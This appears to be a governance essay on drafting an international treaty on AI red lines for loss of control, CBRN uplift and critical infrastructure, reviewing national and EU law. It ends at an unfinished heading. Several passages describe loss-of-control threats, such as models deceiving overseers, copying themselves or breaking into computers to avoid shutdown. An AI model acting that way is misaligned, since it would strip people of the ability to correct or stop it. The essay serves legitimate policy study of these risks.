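# Drafting an international agreement on AI red lines where national law is missing: loss of control, CBRN weapons and critical infrastructure

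## AI red lines and why a treaty drafter looks for national law

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence considered too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The definition comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign of September 2025 for governments to agree on such limits internationally. Its organisers are mainly concerned with general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the base for other systems. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, while the risks reach every country. A ban in a single country would leave developers free to work elsewhere.

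A diplomat drafting an international agreement on AI red lines would normally begin by collecting what states already forbid at home and borrowing the wording that works. National law offers very little to borrow for three of the dangers: loss of control over AI systems, AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI in charge of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Whether this gap rules out a treaty or only makes one harder to write depends partly on law and partly on how negotiators work.

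### Kinds of prohibition

A drafter can prohibit a capability, a use or an outcome. A capability prohibition limits what a system can do, for example by barring developers from releasing a model able to copy itself to other computers without permission. A use prohibition limits what people do with a system, for example by barring public authorities from using AI to give citizens a social score. An outcome prohibition bars a harmful result, such as an AI system blacking out a national grid, however it happens. The choice determines when a breach occurs. Inspectors could catch a forbidden capability in testing, before anyone is hurt, if a good test exists. A forbidden use comes to light when someone acts, and a forbidden outcome only after the damage is done.

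The Global Call's organisers sort their examples into "uses" and "behaviours", meaning what systems can do. The sorting is loose, with malicious cyber use listed under behaviours, but the organisers endorse none of the examples and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. That is reasonable for a campaign, but a treaty text needs more care because the parties must know what evidence would prove a breach.

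Prohibitions also differ in whether they allow exceptions. An absolute ban might provide that an AI system may never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A conditional ban might prevent a company from deploying a model with some dangerous capability until it has brought the risk below a stated level. Read strictly, the Global Call's definition covers only absolute bans, but much of the precedent its organisers cite is conditional. In the Seoul Commitments of 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and the campaign's own example on self-replication forbids it only "without explicit human authorization". A drafter who takes the definition's "under any circumstances" literally therefore cannot use much of this precedent. Allowing exceptions means writing the conditions for them, and a reluctant government will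 look for leeway in those conditions.

The last distinction is between hard law, which is enforceable, and soft law, such as guidance, codes and strategies, which is not. The EU AI Act, for example, is hard law and bans social scoring in the European Union. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted, urges the same ban but gives courts no means to enforce it. Agreements between states can likewise be binding treaties or political declarations. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 is a declaration. Its company signatories promised some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns when systems go wrong, but it was unclear how anyone would enforce these promises, according to BetaKit's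 *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which is addressed to governments, began on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. iHLS, in *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026*, named a third coordinator, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the launch press release, more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed. By July 2026 more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

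The request is for governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make the red lines operational, with robust enforcement. The organisers' own plan for that date is much more modest and would only start the process of reaching agreement. They hoped for either a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers of willing states would launch negotiations on a binding treaty. The treaty they imagine would contain a list of prohibitions, a verification system that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee both.

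As of December 2026, the larger goal is out of reach and even the smaller one looks unlikely. Governments have announced no agreed list of red lines, although the issue drew more high-level attention in the autumn than the campaign's organisers could have counted on. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, pressed for red lines and common safety limits in early September. Two weeks later, the President of the Republic of Finland and Norway's prime minister issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's office reported in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) that 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it at launch. Within days, *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued by the campaign's managers and a partner organisation (CeSIA, The Future Society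 and AI Safety Connect), put the number at more than 27 heads of state and government. The three organisations welcomed the appeal and, a year into the campaign, were still urging all of these governments to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them.

Leaders from 31 countries joined the appeal's supporters at an online meeting on 28 October. A plan followed for experts to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. The Paris Call came on 9 November, with six governments and ten companies as its first signatories. It set no shared risk limits, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed. President Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to dpa-AFX's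 report from a summit in Barbados, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

At the same summit, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) both report that he wanted them to develop it within a year. That timetable would move the realistic date to late 2027, and a risk management framework need not contain any prohibitions. The coalition is growing quickly, but its members have so far committed only to testing, warning and talking.

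### Two lists of domains

The list of prohibitions for an agreement is less settled than the campaign's confidence suggests. The fullest record of a discussion about them comes from the Seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session there, 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society in 16 countries named the AI risks they would never permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their answers into seven domains and warns that the specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus. The Global Call's organisers list six domains and say that all six came up independently in every workshop they held, including the London session.

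| Athens Roundtable | Global Call |
|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | Mass manipulation; children's safety (two separate domains) |
| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| CBRN threats | CBRN uplift |
| Cyber-offensive capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | No separate domain |
| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | Lethal autonomous weapons |
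| Human rights and justice | No separate domain |

"Independently" overstates it, since The Future Society ran the London session and helps to run the campaign. The two lists still overlap considerably, and they match completely on loss of control and CBRN weapons. But agreement on a heading does not bring agreement on a text. Lethal autonomous weapons are on both lists, yet in November 2026 governments extended their talks on them to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

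The lists differ on critical infrastructure. In the Global Call's examples, it is a target that an AI agent might attack. The London participants also worried about an AI system that runs the grid with the operator's full approval. A prohibition on the first would bind the attacker and whoever released the tool, while a prohibition on the second would bind the utility company. A drafter who wants to limit the utility cannot cite the campaign's six domains for support.

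### Three domains and the claim of irreversibility

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut it down. The experts in London had in mind models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves to avoid shutdown, or improve their own abilities faster than anyone can check. CBRN uplift is the help an AI system gives someone in making or using weapons of mass destruction. The need for years of training and laboratory access now keeps most people from trying, and the fear is that step-by-step instructions from a model could remove that need. In critical infrastructure, an AI system might directly control a power grid, a water system or a financial market, and one error or successful manipulation could spread from network to network before a person steps in.

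The Global Call's organisers say the primary purpose of any red line is to prevent the most severe and potentially irreversible harms, and The Future Society uses similar language for all of its domains. This argument is strongest for loss of control. People can still repair the damage after most accidents, but losing control of an AI system would take away the means of repair. The London participants were partly concerned that once a system can hide its goals or secure its own survival, there may be very little time to intervene. For CBRN weapons, the argument rests on the number of possible deaths and the fact that nobody can recall an engineered pathogen once it is spreading.

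The claim of irreversibility is weaker for infrastructure. Engineers can restore a grid, so the harm is irreversible only if the outage is long or wide enough to kill people. Irreversibility also doesn't cleanly separate these three domains from others, since The Future Society also attributes it to the long-term effects of manipulation on children. Calling the three domains the most severe and least reversible is therefore a judgment about scale and speed, without a common measurement to support it. Governments have partly endorsed this judgment. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 nations and the EU listed models that evade human oversight and models that help non-state actors pursue chemical or biological weapons among the severe risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

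### Treaty, custom and the uses of national law

International law does not require states to legislate on a subject before they make a treaty about it. A treaty binds a state because the state consents, usually by signing and then ratifying, so a state that stays out is not bound. Coalitions of willing states created the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, both of which the Global Call's organisers cite as encouragement, but neither treaty binds the military powers that refused to join. An AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise not bind the home governments of most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

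By contrast, Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, describes customary international law as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". Under the 2018 conclusions of the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, a customary rule requires state practice that is widespread, representative and consistent. States must also follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not from habit or convenience. Statutes and administrative acts count as practice. A resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule by itself, so a General Assembly text of the kind the campaign hoped for would not be enough.

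Customary international law is attractive because it binds even states that never signed anything, except a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. But it can't yet supply prohibitions specific to AI in these three domains, because there is no general practice to support them. Even across AI governance as a whole, only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. There are older rules on the weapons themselves, which are extensive for CBRN, but the drafter of a new AI prohibition has to work by treaty. The lack of national law is no legal obstacle to doing so.

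A negotiator would look to national law first for wording that someone has already had to apply. The phrase "meaningful human control", which recurs in the Global Call's examples and in the London discussion, is hard to apply. An inspector would have to decide whether an employee who approves everything a machine recommends is controlling anything, a problem the London participants called rubber-stamping. When a statute uses such a phrase, a regulator has to say what satisfies it, company lawyers test its limits, and eventually a court rules on it. If the phrase first appears in a treaty, all of this happens after ratification, when governments have to renegotiate to change a word.

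National law is also evidence of what governments will accept. Goldberg observes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments differ sharply over which AI risks matter, above all between the developed and the developing world. Their summit speeches do little to show what limits each would accept. A government that has passed a ban has already overcome the objections of its own ministries and companies. Its exceptions are as useful to a negotiator as the ban, because a carve-out for defence or national security shows which limits the government is likely to refuse again. Bans are weaker evidence when they come from countries with no frontier developers, which give up little by restricting them. Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty jurisdictions because none of them hosts a frontier developer.

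Enforcement also depends on national law. The Global Call's organisers sketch a scheme in which an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance, while each state would turn the agreement into domestic law and set up regulators to license systems, order audits and punish violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention's international verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, but the treaty still obliges every party to pass implementing laws and designate a national authority. A country that already has a ban and a regulator can give the new duty to people who know the field. Other countries must create an agency after signing or give the duty to an existing body with other work. The second outcome is more likely, because most of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in charge of AI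 have mandates older than general-purpose models. A drafter cannot assume that these bodies' powers extend to the company that trained the model.

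## What twenty jurisdictions prohibit and where their law is silent

Schwab and colleagues say they made the first clause-by-clause inventory of how countries without a frontier developer govern general-purpose AI. They found 127 prohibitions. One concerns CBRN weapons, none concerns offensive hacking, and none stops an AI system from running critical infrastructure. These numbers depend heavily on what the researchers agreed to count. A drafter should know the counting rules before quoting the numbers to another government, and may want to repeat the count with different rules.

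### How the inventory works

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen others: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. A jurisdiction qualified if no company headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for a "frontier" model under California law. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada build general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that neither company has crossed the threshold. They also selected jurisdictions for regional spread and for languages the team could read, and they warn against generalising from the sample to other countries.

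Five researchers divided up the jurisdictions and worked from 8 June to 30 July 2026. They searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms for each jurisdiction. They did not accept news reports or legal summaries as sources. An outside expert then checked the findings for each jurisdiction. A foreign ministry's legal department could manage a project of this size.

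To enter the inventory, a document had to either define general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or contain a working provision on a risk specific to general-purpose models. That provision had to cover assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring, or reporting serious incidents. Only loss of control and CBRN uplift always counted as risks specific to general-purpose models, even in a document about AI in general. Apart from national strategies, a document also had to direct someone to do something. Bills before a legislature and guidance could qualify. In total, 101 documents met the criteria.

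The researchers then normally made one record for each relevant section of a document. They copied out the wording and noted who had to obey, how binding the document was and which risks it named. For a prohibition, they also noted whether it targeted a capability, a use or an outcome, and whether it allowed exceptions. They assigned a risk only where the text supported it, so a rule would not count as being about infrastructure risk merely because it addressed water companies. This produced 382 records. The totals show how much text deals with a subject but are a poor guide to how strict that text is, because a long statute with many sections yields more records than a short one with a single sweeping ban.

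The method's most useful feature for a treaty drafter is that it records "confirmed absences". The team recorded one when a researcher completed the search and found nothing in one of the four areas, and marked the coverage as uncertain when the search was incomplete. A negotiator can therefore tell a country with no rules from one whose law was not fully searched. South Africa is the clearest case of confirmed absence, with no rules in any of the four areas after its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

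Schwab and colleagues report 205 confirmed absences and describe each as a finding about a jurisdiction and an area. This cannot be true of all 205, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas give only 80 combinations. Most presumably refer to single documents, and none is specific to one danger. For example, the team confirmed that Nigeria has no provision on prohibitions or monitoring, but it did not search separately for a Nigerian ban on AI in power grids. The team got its zero counts for hacking and infrastructure by sorting the prohibitions it had found.

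### What the 127 prohibitions forbid

The prohibitions area contains 183 provisions, of which 127 prohibit something and 56 only require someone to watch for incidents. Eighteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in the area, although Chile's exist only in a bill.

Ninety of the prohibitions target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are in binding law, but only a fifth of the capability prohibitions (about five) are. A drafter who wants to stop a dangerous model before its release therefore has very few binding rules to learn from, even though the red lines campaign's examples mostly describe what systems must not be able to do. Sixteen of the 24 capability prohibitions come from two countries, the UAE with ten and Australia with six.

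Some of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted are also prohibitions only in a loose sense. The EU and Brazil mostly write "shall not". Japan and Taiwan mainly require steps to reduce a harm, and a company that takes them has complied even if the harm still happens. Australia, India, Israel and the UAE rely on "should". Across all four areas of the inventory, only 64 provisions use the language of prohibition, so at least 63 of the 127 must be instructions or recommendations. Only 39 of the 127 are absolute, so fewer than a third would meet the Global Call's definition of a red line.

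The researchers also sorted the prohibitions by the domains listed by the Athens Roundtable and the Global Call. Fifty-four percent (68 or 69 prohibitions) fit the Athens list, and 43 percent (54 or 55) fit the Global Call's six domains. Nearly half of the prohibitions therefore appear on neither list. Both counts leave out lethal autonomous weapons because the researchers did not examine military AI.

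Surveillance explains most of the difference between the two figures. Of the fifteen prohibitions in the Athens domain of human rights and justice, twelve concern surveillance and three concern AI taking over the work of judges. Nine of the twelve fall outside the Global Call's six domains. Eight of those nine come from the EU AI Act, which restricts practices such as scraping facial images and identifying people in public by their biometric data in real time. Schwab and colleagues call this the largest body of binding AI prohibition law in their sample. Governments have legislated most firmly on surveillance, which the campaign mentions among its examples but leaves out of its main list. An agreement built on the six domains would leave out the best-developed national wording available.

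### The severe domains

Only six of the jurisdictions (the UAE, Australia, France, India, Taiwan and the EU) prohibit anything in the domains with the gravest possible harm, so the single CBRN prohibition must come from one of them. Schwab and colleagues do not name the document it appears in. They have published their lists of documents, definitions and public bodies, but not the records of individual provisions, which are available to researchers on request. A drafter working on the CBRN clause should request them, because this prohibition may be the only civilian precedent in the sample.

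The paper gives no total for loss of control, and its figures are inconsistent. According to the text, "more than half" of the provisions in the severe domains concern loss of control, and nearly three quarters of those are in Emirati documents. But if CBRN has one prohibition, and hacking and infrastructure have none, all the other provisions must concern loss of control. Six jurisdictions have at least one provision each, so loss of control must make up at least five in six of the provisions.

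The likely share is higher still. The five jurisdictions other than the UAE must together have at least four loss-of-control provisions. If those four are a little over a quarter of all loss-of-control provisions, the total is about fifteen of sixteen, and "more than half" would be an odd description of that share. The researchers may have counted some provisions under several dangers, or included some that require monitoring without prohibiting anything.

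Two other statements have similar problems. The paper says that all but one of the prohibitions in the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights, yet it also lists both the EU and Taiwan as having prohibitions in the severe domains. It lists at least ten prohibitions for the UAE in one passage, but groups it with countries that have "one or two" in another. According to the working paper, the data are still being revised. The broad pattern does not depend on these details, but a drafter should not quote the shares for loss of control in a negotiation.

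Most of the Emirati provisions are also not legally binding. The researchers found only two binding provisions in the UAE, both conditional bans in the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own regulations. Even if both concern loss of control, the UAE's other provisions on it are guidance, ethics principles or something similar. The wording of the Emirati provisions also differs greatly from that of provisions elsewhere, and no two jurisdictions use the same threshold or trigger.

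The same governments are more willing to call for assessments of these dangers. Eleven provisions require or recommend assessing CBRN risk, and eleven do so for loss-of-control risk.

| Danger | Provisions that prohibit | Provisions on assessing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | 1 | 11 |
| Loss of control | About 15, by inference | 11 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 0 | 21, covering cyber risk in general |
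| Autonomous control of infrastructure | 0 | No separate figure |

Six of the eleven CBRN provisions apply before a model's release. Five of these are in EU documents, and the sixth is in AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework in Singapore. Three more give the task to public authorities. Five loss-of-control provisions apply before release, all of them in the EU, and four give the task to public authorities. South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU that has put binding assessment duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Its law doesn't mention CBRN weapons or loss of control, although it does mention critical infrastructure.

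An assessment provision does not prohibit anything. Unless another rule prevents it, a developer can find that its model would help someone make a pathogen, record the finding and release the model. In most cases the authorities would not learn of the finding, because fewer than a quarter of all the risk assessment provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority. The CBRN provisions are still worth collecting, because a government has to describe CBRN risk in order to require its assessment, and a treaty clause will need such a description. The contrast with the single prohibition also suggests that governments recognise the danger but have not decided what to forbid.

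### Older law as an explanation

Schwab and colleagues argue that the pattern reflects legal history, with prohibitions more common where a country already had a law that could be extended to include them, such as a criminal code or an online safety act. Extending an existing offence to AI takes only an amendment, and the old law already specifies who is bound and who enforces it.

In the UK, Peru and Brazil, the binding provisions are in laws other than a general AI act. All twelve of the UK's provisions are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Peru's one binding law on the subject is a criminal statute. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, but the country still has the second-largest body of binding provisions in the sample, because its criminal, electoral and judicial law contains them.

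CBRN weapons and hacking are both covered by older laws to which AI prohibitions could have been added, but the inventory contains only one prohibition across the two domains. The national laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires have existed for decades, and the UK, for one, has had a Computer Misuse Act since 1990. If an older law were enough to produce AI prohibitions, these two domains should be among those with the most.

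A likelier explanation is that legislators mention AI when an older offence leaves a gap. A law against sexual images of children may cover only images of real children, so a generated image can fall outside it until parliament changes the wording. A law against making nerve agents has no such gap, because it applies to anyone who makes them, whether the instructions came from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. The researchers counted criminal law only where it names AI or AI-made material. A comprehensive older ban could therefore be missing from their figures, and a zero may mean that existing law already fully covers the underlying act. This explanation is also untested. Testing it would require reading the weapons and computer crime statutes of all twenty jurisdictions, which was not part of the study.

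Loss of control is a problem for the researchers' theory for a different reason. No traditional offence covers a machine that resists being switched off, so the theory predicts almost no prohibitions in this domain. It has more than any other severe domain, but few of them can be binding. Having an existing law to build on seems to matter less for whether a government writes a prohibition down than for whether the prohibition has any force. The figures on targets support this, since use prohibitions, which resemble older law, are more than twice as likely to be binding as capability prohibitions. However, an existing law is not always necessary. The EU put its surveillance bans into a new statute, although data protection law had laid the groundwork.

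### No AI ban is not the same as no law

Taiwan shows that an inventory of AI-specific laws can miss much of the law that applies to AI. Its legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. According to Law.asia's *AI Basic Act*, the Act leaves room for banning some AI products or uses but does not specify which, so it contains no red lines for a drafter to borrow. Yet the *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告*, a report by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) on AI's effects on children and young people, maintains that there is no legal vacuum. The Criminal Code and the laws on child welfare and personal data, it says, continue to apply, within their scope, to conduct that involves AI.

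MODA has also built this distinction into its AI Risk Classification Framework of 7 July 2026, one of the eleven provisions on CBRN assessment that Schwab and colleagues counted. *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, by Tseng and Cheng, explains that the authority for each sector first lists how people use AI in its field and identifies the risks. It then rates how much harm could follow, ignoring any protection that existing laws provide. It considers whether those laws are sufficient only after this rating, and plans new measures where they are not.

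The framework does not directly bind private parties and does not cover military AI. MODA's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), the official text, requires sector authorities to follow the procedure and advises industry and the public on which parts to read. According to an earlier ministry page, MODA's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, the authorities are supposed to turn the framework's principles into binding rules for their own fields. Taiwan may therefore have more for a drafter to use in a few years.

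A treaty drafter could work in the same order, first describing the danger and then looking for any law that already covers it, whether or not that law mentions AI. The inventory by Schwab and colleagues would then need an extra column for general law, and the three domains would probably differ considerably in that column.

Most of these jurisdictions probably already criminalize building a CBRN weapon. The company whose model gave the instructions would be harder to prosecute. Ordinary criminal law usually requires proof that the company knew of the plan or meant to help, and a developer with millions of users normally knows nothing about any one of them. A treaty would therefore fill a narrow gap by defining the developer's duty.

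The relevant law on infrastructure is probably in the licences and safety rules for power stations, water companies and banks. The inventory has a category for critical infrastructure among its economic sectors, but none of the 25 documents that govern a single sector falls into it. This may be partly because of the inclusion criteria. Rules on CBRN and loss of control were included automatically, but a rule on general AI systems in power stations would count only if it defined general-purpose AI or addressed a risk specific to such models. The inventory might therefore have left out a regulator's ban on any AI system operating a reactor without a human. This makes the zero for infrastructure less reliable than the zero for CBRN, where automatic inclusion made relevant rules easier to find.

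Loss of control comes closest to having no applicable law. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers to avoid being shut down, a hacking statute may apply in principle, but such statutes require a person who intended the break-in, and there may not be one. Product safety and negligence law could make the developer pay for the damage afterwards, but neither clearly prohibits building or running such a system.

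### What the researchers left out

The inventory's largest omission is the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Schwab and colleagues also excluded American state laws, so the inventory lacks California's SB 53, which puts duties on frontier developers aimed at catastrophic risk. The inventory cannot show what the governments of the leading developers would accept.

The researchers also left out defence and national security, partly because many of the rules there are secret. Outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. This matters most for CBRN weapons, where a government might well regulate AI through classified instructions to its laboratories and agencies. The count of one includes only published civilian rules.

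The inventory also excludes court decisions, on the ground that a court interpreting a law does not create the duty in it. That is reasonable for counting duties, but a drafter who takes a phrase from the inventory would have to check separately whether any court has ruled on it.

The team also did not observe whether anyone obeys the provisions. Its interviews suggest that the label "soft law" can mislead. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Guidance from the UAE's central bank is also formally soft, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. The Emirati ethics principles have no comparable threat behind them, so the interviews give little reason to think that most of the loss-of-control provisions are binding in practice.

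The one existing treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, does not fill the gaps in national law. Schwab and colleagues found neither loss of control nor CBRN uplift in its text. Eight of the jurisdictions in the sample helped negotiate it or signed it, but this gave them no duty directed at general-purpose models.

The study's findings also call for some caution because one of its five authors belongs to The Future Society, whose list the study uses to assess national law. A finding that governments have left gaps also suits a campaign for international action. However, the researchers published figures that are awkward for the campaign, such as the poor fit between its six domains and the EU's surveillance bans.

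The team also used a language model, Claude Opus, to help find provisions and propose how to classify them for 471 of the 587 records, 98 of which came from translated text. A researcher checked every proposal against the original or its translation before accepting it. This check is important because models tend to overstate what a text covers. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which used models to classify about 1,000 documents on AI governance, warns that they sometimes credited a text with covering a subject merely because it contained the language of governance. A human reviewer can catch that error but is less likely to notice a clause that the model never proposed, and in these three domains a missed clause would do more damage than a false one. The outside experts were a partial safeguard, since they could point out documents that the team had overlooked.

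A drafter who wants to extend the inventory can start with two existing collections. The list of 101 documents is public, with links to the sources and twelve worked examples of documents that failed the entry test. For the United States, there is AGORA, an open collection of AI laws, standards and other governance documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes it as covering the United States and other countries, with summaries and tags by subject. MIT drew its sample from AGORA, and most of the documents in that sample were American government proposals, largely federal. The drafter would have to separate enacted laws from proposals before adding any documents to a count of what states prohibit.

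## What the EU, the United States and China require in place of a ban

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, and the leading American ones also sell in the European Union, so the rules of these three jurisdictions matter more to a treaty than those of smaller markets. For the severe dangers, these rules mostly require a developer to assess the risk, write down how it will manage it, and report what goes wrong. Two American state legislatures went further and passed bills that banned deploying a model that was too dangerous. California's governor vetoed the first, and New York's ban appears to have been in force for about a week.

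### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices the EU prohibits. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as manipulative, exploitative, social control and surveillance practices, and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* summarises the eight original categories, among them social scoring, real-time biometric identification and predictive policing based only on profiling. None of the eight concerns CBRN weapons, loss of control or critical infrastructure.

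The bans are also conditional. The first, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, makes a manipulative system illegal only if its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A regulator would have to prove each element, but the company does not decide how much harm is significant. A treaty drafter could borrow the list of forbidden acts, "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use", which covers the seller, the business that installs the system and the person who operates it.

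In 2026, EU legislators amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It added two bans, effective 2 December 2026, to the list (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) describes the first as a conditional ban that carries the Act's highest tier of penalties.

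Both additions are in fields where governments already had many prohibitions. The United States shows the same preference. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), and nearly all states now ban intimate deepfakes made without consent. These deepfakes have identifiable victims, and few companies would openly defend making them. Legislators have neither advantage when they try to ban a dangerous capability before anyone has used it.

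### What the EU asks of the strongest models

The AI Act addresses the severe dangers in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents, as RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out. The article is binding, but it does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation or prohibit the release of a model whose risk exceeds a set level.

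The Act also has a gap on loss of control, which can happen with a model that is not on sale. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but a company that keeps its most capable model for internal use could argue that it has no duties for that model.

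The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories always to examine four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The CBRN entry covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase their potential impact.

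Critical infrastructure is not one of the Code's four risks. The Code mentions it as a target of cyberattacks and lists a model's access to infrastructure among the possible sources of risk. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI system that runs a grid with the operator's approval therefore falls outside the four risks, although the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems put conditions on some uses of that kind.

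For each of the four risks, a signatory defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that the signatory repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

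The company must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the procedure does not require the company to wait for approval. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days for the full version if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company has already sent an interim report with its reasons.

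A company can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta announced in July 2025 that it would. *Article 55* then requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Its legal duties are the same as a signatory's, but it has not promised to hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. Although the EU has no ban in the three domains, the Commission can also require the provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus has also expanded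 the AI Office's enforcement role.

The effect on the rest of the world is uncertain. "The market" in the AI Act means the EU market, so a company ordered to withdraw a model could still sell it elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views on how far EU rules spread. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that a separate version for each market would be expensive because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. This argument is stronger for safeguards that a company trains into a model than for a decision to withhold it, because a company can withhold a model from one region without changing it.

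### Two American bans on deployment

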